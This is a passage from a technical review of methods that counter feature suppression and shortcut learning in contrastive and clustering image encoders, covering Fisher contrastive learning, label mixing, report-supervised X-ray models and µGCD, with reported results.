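The zero-flow encoder represents the patch too. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed images from its representations, they recovered both the patch and the photograph, whereas SimCLR's representations yielded only the patch. The method therefore prevents suppression without removing the shortcut, and clusters of its representations could still follow the patch. It also needs the additional network during training.

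Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, replace the contrastive loss with a criterion from classical statistics. They treat each image as a class with two members, its two views, and maximise

$$\mathrm{tr}\left[(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Sigma_B\right].$$

Here $\Sigma_B$ measures how much representations vary between images, $\Sigma_W$ measures how much they vary between views of one image, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. For uncorrelated features, the score is roughly the sum of each feature's ratio of between-image to within-image variation. If colour has a ratio of 100 and the object a ratio of 20, an encoder that records both scores about 120. Learning the object therefore raises the score even when colour already identifies every image, provided the encoder has the capacity to record both.

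In a simulation with two classes, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 85.3% accuracy with this criterion and 58.0% with SimCLR. Each example had two informative measurements and 16 of pure noise. The informative measurements varied most, which favours a criterion that rewards variation between images. The simulation doesn't show what happens when a single useless feature varies most.

Wu and colleagues also trained encoders on 10,298 images of white blood cells and fine-tuned them to recognise a rare form of leukaemia. Their method correctly classified 18 of 24 new patients (75.0%), and SimCLR correctly classified 16 (66.7%).

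### Adding class labels or text

None of these objectives specifies that the object is what matters. Labels can, and a simple way to use them is to mix two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}} + (1 - \beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlabelled}} .$$

Labels can be used by mixing the ordinary contrastive loss with a term that pulls together images with the same label. Xue and colleagues proved that in their linear model this mixture can keep features that each loss alone would drop. On MNIST with random bits, the mixture raised accuracy from 61.2% without labels to 79.4%.

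They also tested it on CIFAR-100 with one random bit, using labels for the 20 broad groups. Accuracy on those groups was 52.3% without labels, 61.1% with only the labelled loss and 63.9% with both losses. On the 100 finer classes, for which the network had no labels, the mixture reached 35.7%, compared with 34.1% without labels. A network twice as wide, trained without any labels, reached 38.5% on the finer classes, so group labels mainly help the network distinguish the broad groups.

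Captions and reports can supply more detail than class labels. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, compared a network trained on chest X-rays and their written reports with one trained on labels for five conditions. They assigned a symbol to each condition and stamped symbols on 90% of the training X-rays. The symbols matched the patient's conditions on nine out of ten of the stamped X-rays. They then fine-tuned both networks on a small set of unmarked X-rays.

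In the hardest test, the symbol for a condition appeared only on X-rays of patients who didn't have it. The score is the chance that the network ranks a patient with the condition above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Network trained on marked X-rays | Unmarked test images | Misleading symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, before fine-tuning | 0.872 | 0.001 |
| Labels, after fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.012 |
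| Reports, before fine-tuning | 0.686 | 0.165 |
| Reports, after fine-tuning | 0.804 | 0.648 |

The network trained on reports also relied heavily on the symbols at first, since its score of 0.165 is far worse than guessing. Its main advantage was that fine-tuning removed much of that reliance. Palepu and Beam attribute this to the reports, which contain more information than five yes-or-no answers.

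Palepu and Beam's comparison is biased in favour of training on reports. The network trained on labels kept its old classifier during fine-tuning, and that classifier had learned to use the symbols. The other network received a new classifier that had not been trained on them. Giving both networks new classifiers would separate the effect of the reports from the effect of the old classifier. Palepu and Beam also didn't test an encoder trained on images alone, so their study doesn't show that adding text to such training helps. CLIP's reliance on logos suggests that text can also introduce shortcuts.

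### Using labels to choose the grouping

Labels for some classes can also show an encoder how to group the rest. Vaze and colleagues developed µGCD for this purpose, as an improvement on SimGCD. It uses the same Clevr-4 labels, for five of a property's ten values, and works in four steps:

1. Train an encoder with a contrastive loss on all the images and a second loss that pulls together labelled images of the same class.
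2. Add a classifier with ten outputs, and make two copies of the whole network, a student and a teacher.
3. Give the two copies different views of each image, and train the student to match the teacher's output, which serves as a pseudo-label. On labelled images, also train the student to predict the true class.
4. Keep updating the teacher's weights as a running average of the student's.

The loss for the student is

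$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \lambda_1)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}} + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}} - \lambda_2 H(\bar{p}),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the student's average output over a batch and $H$ is its entropy. The last term rewards the student for using all ten groups. The slow-moving teacher makes the pseudo-labels steadier, so an early mistake is less likely to reinforce itself.

These are the clustering accuracies for small networks without pretraining, in per cent, with a fully supervised network for comparison.

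| Method | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimGCD | 58.1 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 67.6 | 80.1 |
| µGCD | 69.8 | 94.9 | 99.5 | 75.5 | 84.9 |
| Labels for every class | 99.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 99.0 |

The same method can group the same images by colour or by shape, depending on the labels. K-means on a frozen encoder can't do this, as the masked autoencoder's colour clusters showed. µGCD did worse than SimGCD on shape because some of its classifier's outputs went unused. Texture remains difficult, with 99.0% accuracy on the five labelled textures but only 55.5% on the five new ones.

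The labels also cover a sizeable share of the images, about a quarter, and the method must be given the total number of classes in advance. Choosing suitable views still matters, since recolouring Clevr-4 images did harm when the labels were for colour.

Photographs show the same benefit. Starting from DINOv2, SimGCD sorted car models with 71.5% accuracy and µGCD with 76.1%, compared with 29.4% for k-means alone. On car models it had no labels for, µGCD was 68.9% accurate, compared with 31.8% for k-means, so it had learned from the labelled cars what kind of difference separates car models.

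Of the remedies described here, only SimGCD and µGCD have been tested with pseudo-labels like those in clustering methods, and both also use contrastive training and true labels. The tests of temperature, hard negatives, implicit feature modification, larger representations, paired text and new audio captions all used contrastive losses. Multistage learning runs k-means, but only to choose the comparison images for a contrastive loss. Wang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss, as did Wu and colleagues, but neither group tested its new criterion in a clustering method.

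DeepCluster can't use harder comparisons directly because it doesn't compare images with one another during training. The closest equivalent would be to sort the images by colour and then run k-means within each colour, much as cluster normalisation does with a language model's activations.
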